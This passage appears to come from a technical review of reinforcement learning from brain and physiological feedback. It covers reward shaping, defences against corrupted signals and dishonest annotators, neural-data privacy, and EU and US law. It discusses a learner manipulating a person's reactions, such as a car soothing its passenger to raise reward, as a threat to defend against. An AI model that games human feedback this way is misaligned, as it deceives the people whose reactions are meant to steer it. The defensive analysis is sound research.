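$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

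The potentials of all the situations in between cancel out. In an endless task, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can set the potential of every final situation to zero. In both cases this leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the learner does, so the best policy doesn't change.

The proof doesn't require the potential to be accurate. Suppose an attacker has corrupted it so that it is 1 when the robot arm is close to the vase and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The arm gains 0.9 when it moves close to the vase. If it moves away on the next step, it loses 1, which is 0.9 after discounting, so the total is zero. Staying close for longer doesn't help, because each extra step loses 0.1 before discounting, and the discounted total is still zero once the arm leaves.

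McDuff and Kapoor's network predicts pulse height from a single view of the road, so its output could serve as a potential. The car would then lose a little reward at every step it sat still, rather than gain some. McDuff and Kapoor instead added the prediction directly to the reward, and in one version they reduced its weight during training.

The same arithmetic removes the long-run incentive to manipulate a person. If the potential is the live reading, $m_t$, the extra reward is $\gamma m_{t+1} - m_t$. A car that soothes its passenger gains reward when the reading rises but loses the same discounted amount later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an extension of Ng's result to potentials that change during training. The extension requires the potential when the learner leaves one situation and the potential when it arrives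 in the next, so a learner that reuses stored experience would have to store both readings. A passenger's readings also depend on things the learner can't observe, so a designer would need to check that the proof's conditions hold.

This protection has a considerable drawback, because if a corrupted potential can't change the best policy, an accurate one can't either. Suppose the task's own reward depends only on grasping the cup quickly, and the fastest route passes close to the vase. Shaping based on people's alarm might keep the arm away from the vase early in training, but a fully trained arm would still take the fastest route. Potential-based shaping is therefore useful for speeding up learning when the task already has a good reward, but not for adding a preference that nobody has managed to write down. It also offers no protection when decoded feedback is the entire reward, because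 there is then no original best policy to preserve.

#### Why ErrPs don't fit the formula

A potential depends only on the situation, but an ErrP responds to what the machine has just done. The arm might reach the same position with a gentle movement or a violent swing, and only the swing might alarm the viewer. Under the reward $0.5 - p$, four correct-looking movements in a square could each earn up to 0.5 points and leave the arm where it started. The formula for $F$ rules out gaining reward repeatedly in this way.

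Researchers have extended the potential to cover actions, as $\Phi(s,a)$. The best action in a situation is then the one with the largest value of

$$Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s,a),$$

where $Q'$ is the long-run reward that the learner expects with shaping included. If it uses $Q'$ alone, the feedback can change its final policy. Bahrpeyma concludes that advice about actions has to change how the learner chooses actions, and not the reward.

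An earlier method was meant to turn arbitrary advice into a potential during training. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in its proof, which corrected for the potential's starting value instead of its current one. When they tested the method on a grid of four squares, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal, the learner never settled on the best route. With a corrected version, the learner did settle on it, but good advice then slowed it down.

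Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the task's reward alone. The learner keeps a separate estimate, $A(s,a)$, of how much approval an action will bring in the long run, and chooses the action with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \xi A(s,a).$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. The learner found the best route even with the bad adviser, and good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. With an ErrP decoder, $A$ would come from the decoded feedback. Akinola and colleagues used a similar idea with a robot, phasing out brain feedback after early exploration.

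The adviser in these tests was a simple programmed rule. Behboudian and colleagues also chose how quickly the advice faded based on its quality. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 attempts and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know that the feedback is corrupt can't do this. The guarantee covers only the policy at the end of successful training. Bad advice could still make an arm break the vase on its first day, or keep it away from the cup until the developer runs out of time.

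If there is no trustworthy task reward, a developer can limit the learner's actions instead. A car that doesn't control its cabin lights or heating can't use them to calm a passenger. This defence is crude, but it doesn't depend on detecting the manipulation.

### Matching defences to threats

The table judges each defence by the four differences between training and control. "Adapts" refers to a learner that changes the person's real reactions.

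| Defence | Does offline checking help? | Does asking again help? | Does it limit accumulated errors? | Does it work if the learner adapts? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, for alignment | No | Partly | No | Outsiders who add small disturbances |
| Detecting altered signals | Yes, a lot | Yes, for suspicious windows | Partly | No | Outsiders who don't know the detector |
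| Consistency between signals | Yes | A little | Partly | No | Fake heart signals from outsiders or annotators |
| Liveness tests | A little | No | Partly | No | Annotators who use recordings or devices |
| Encrypted, authenticated sensors | No | No | Partly | No | Outsiders who intercept or replace data |
| Planted errors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Inattentive annotators |
| Audits against ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer retrains | Often | Misread reactions and manipulative learners |
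| Averaging across people | Yes | Yes, by asking others | Partly | No | A dishonest minority |
| Data provenance | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer retrains | No | Outsiders who alter files, and sources later found to be bad |
| Potential-based shaping | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, in the final policy | Yes | All three threats, if the task reward is sound |
| Fading advice | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, in the final policy | Yes | All three threats, if the task reward is sound |

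For a laboratory study with stored recordings, the cheapest useful combination is probably provenance records, planted errors and a small set of ratings. A company with remote annotators would also need authenticated sensors and consistency checks. A product that learns from one person in real time has the fewest options, because it can't average across people or hold back a session for checking. It should rely on ratings and strict limits on what the signal can change.

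### Auditing recordings and protecting privacy

Most of these checks work better if developers keep the raw recordings. Developers can't tell from a stored score of 0.8 whether the EEG contained a false pulse, and they need the recording to check again if a better detector becomes available. But keeping neural data creates risks for the people who supplied it. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, a state senator who sponsored Colorado's neural-data law, asking what someone could read from today's data in five years.

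There is already evidence for this concern. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that decoded more than fifty kinds of mental process from brain scans that researchers had archived for other purposes. They recommend basing retention periods on what decoders may be able to do by the time the period ends, not what they can do now. They also recommend encryption that would resist future quantum computers, because an attacker could copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once such computers exist.

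A reasonable compromise is to delete the raw recordings once the audit and any retraining are complete, but keep the scores, ratings and provenance records. The developer could then no longer investigate attacks discovered later. Another option is federated learning, the approach in *SAFE*, which trains a shared decoder without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. This improves privacy, but no central auditor can inspect the raw signals, so checks would have to run on each participant's device.

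#### The European ban on emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission approved non-binding guidelines two days later (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

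The ban could easily cover paid annotators. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, biometric data includes physiological characteristics, and the Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, surprise and amusement. Under the guidelines, the workplace includes any physical or virtual space where people work, and the Dutch data protection authority includes working from home. A company that paid people to wear EEG caps and decoded whether they were "satisfied" with generated images would therefore seriously risk breaking the law.

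The ban is less certain to cover an ErrP decoder, because noticing an error isn't obviously an emotion. Physical states such as pain and fatigue fall outside the ban, and a heart-rate target for exercise may too. But the guidelines treat attitudes as emotions to stop companies from avoiding the ban by changing their terminology, so calling the output "approval" probably wouldn't avoid it.

The exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and general monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify. The safety exception covers life and health but not property, and companies can't reuse the data for another purpose. An employer that measured drivers' emotions to prevent accidents couldn't then use those recordings to train a car to be more pleasant. Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk under the Act.

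#### Neural-data laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* reports that the federal health-privacy law covers medical settings but not most consumer devices. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it.

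State neural data privacy laws regulate the data more than what a company trains with it. *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) describes rules on collection, use, retention and disclosure. Connecticut generally prohibits companies from processing neural data unless doing so is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Montana has detailed requirements for express consent, including for research use. A developer who collected EEG to train a decoder might therefore need new consent to keep it for audits or share it with an outside investigator.

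States define neural data differently, which matters when choosing a signal. Montana's law covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, but excludes non-neural information derived from the downstream physical effects of that activity. It clearly covers EEG, but probably not pulse height or heart rate. Skin conductance could be argued either way, since nerves control sweating but the sensor measures the sweat. A company could avoid some neural-data rules by switching from EEG to a watch, even though the watch's signals may be easier to fake.

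Most states that protect neural data have done so by adding it to their consumer privacy laws, according to *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature. These laws are designed for people who buy and use devices, so they may not protect every paid annotator. But bills proposed in Illinois in 2026 would let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). If they passed, mishandling a large archive of raw EEG would become much more expensive for companies.
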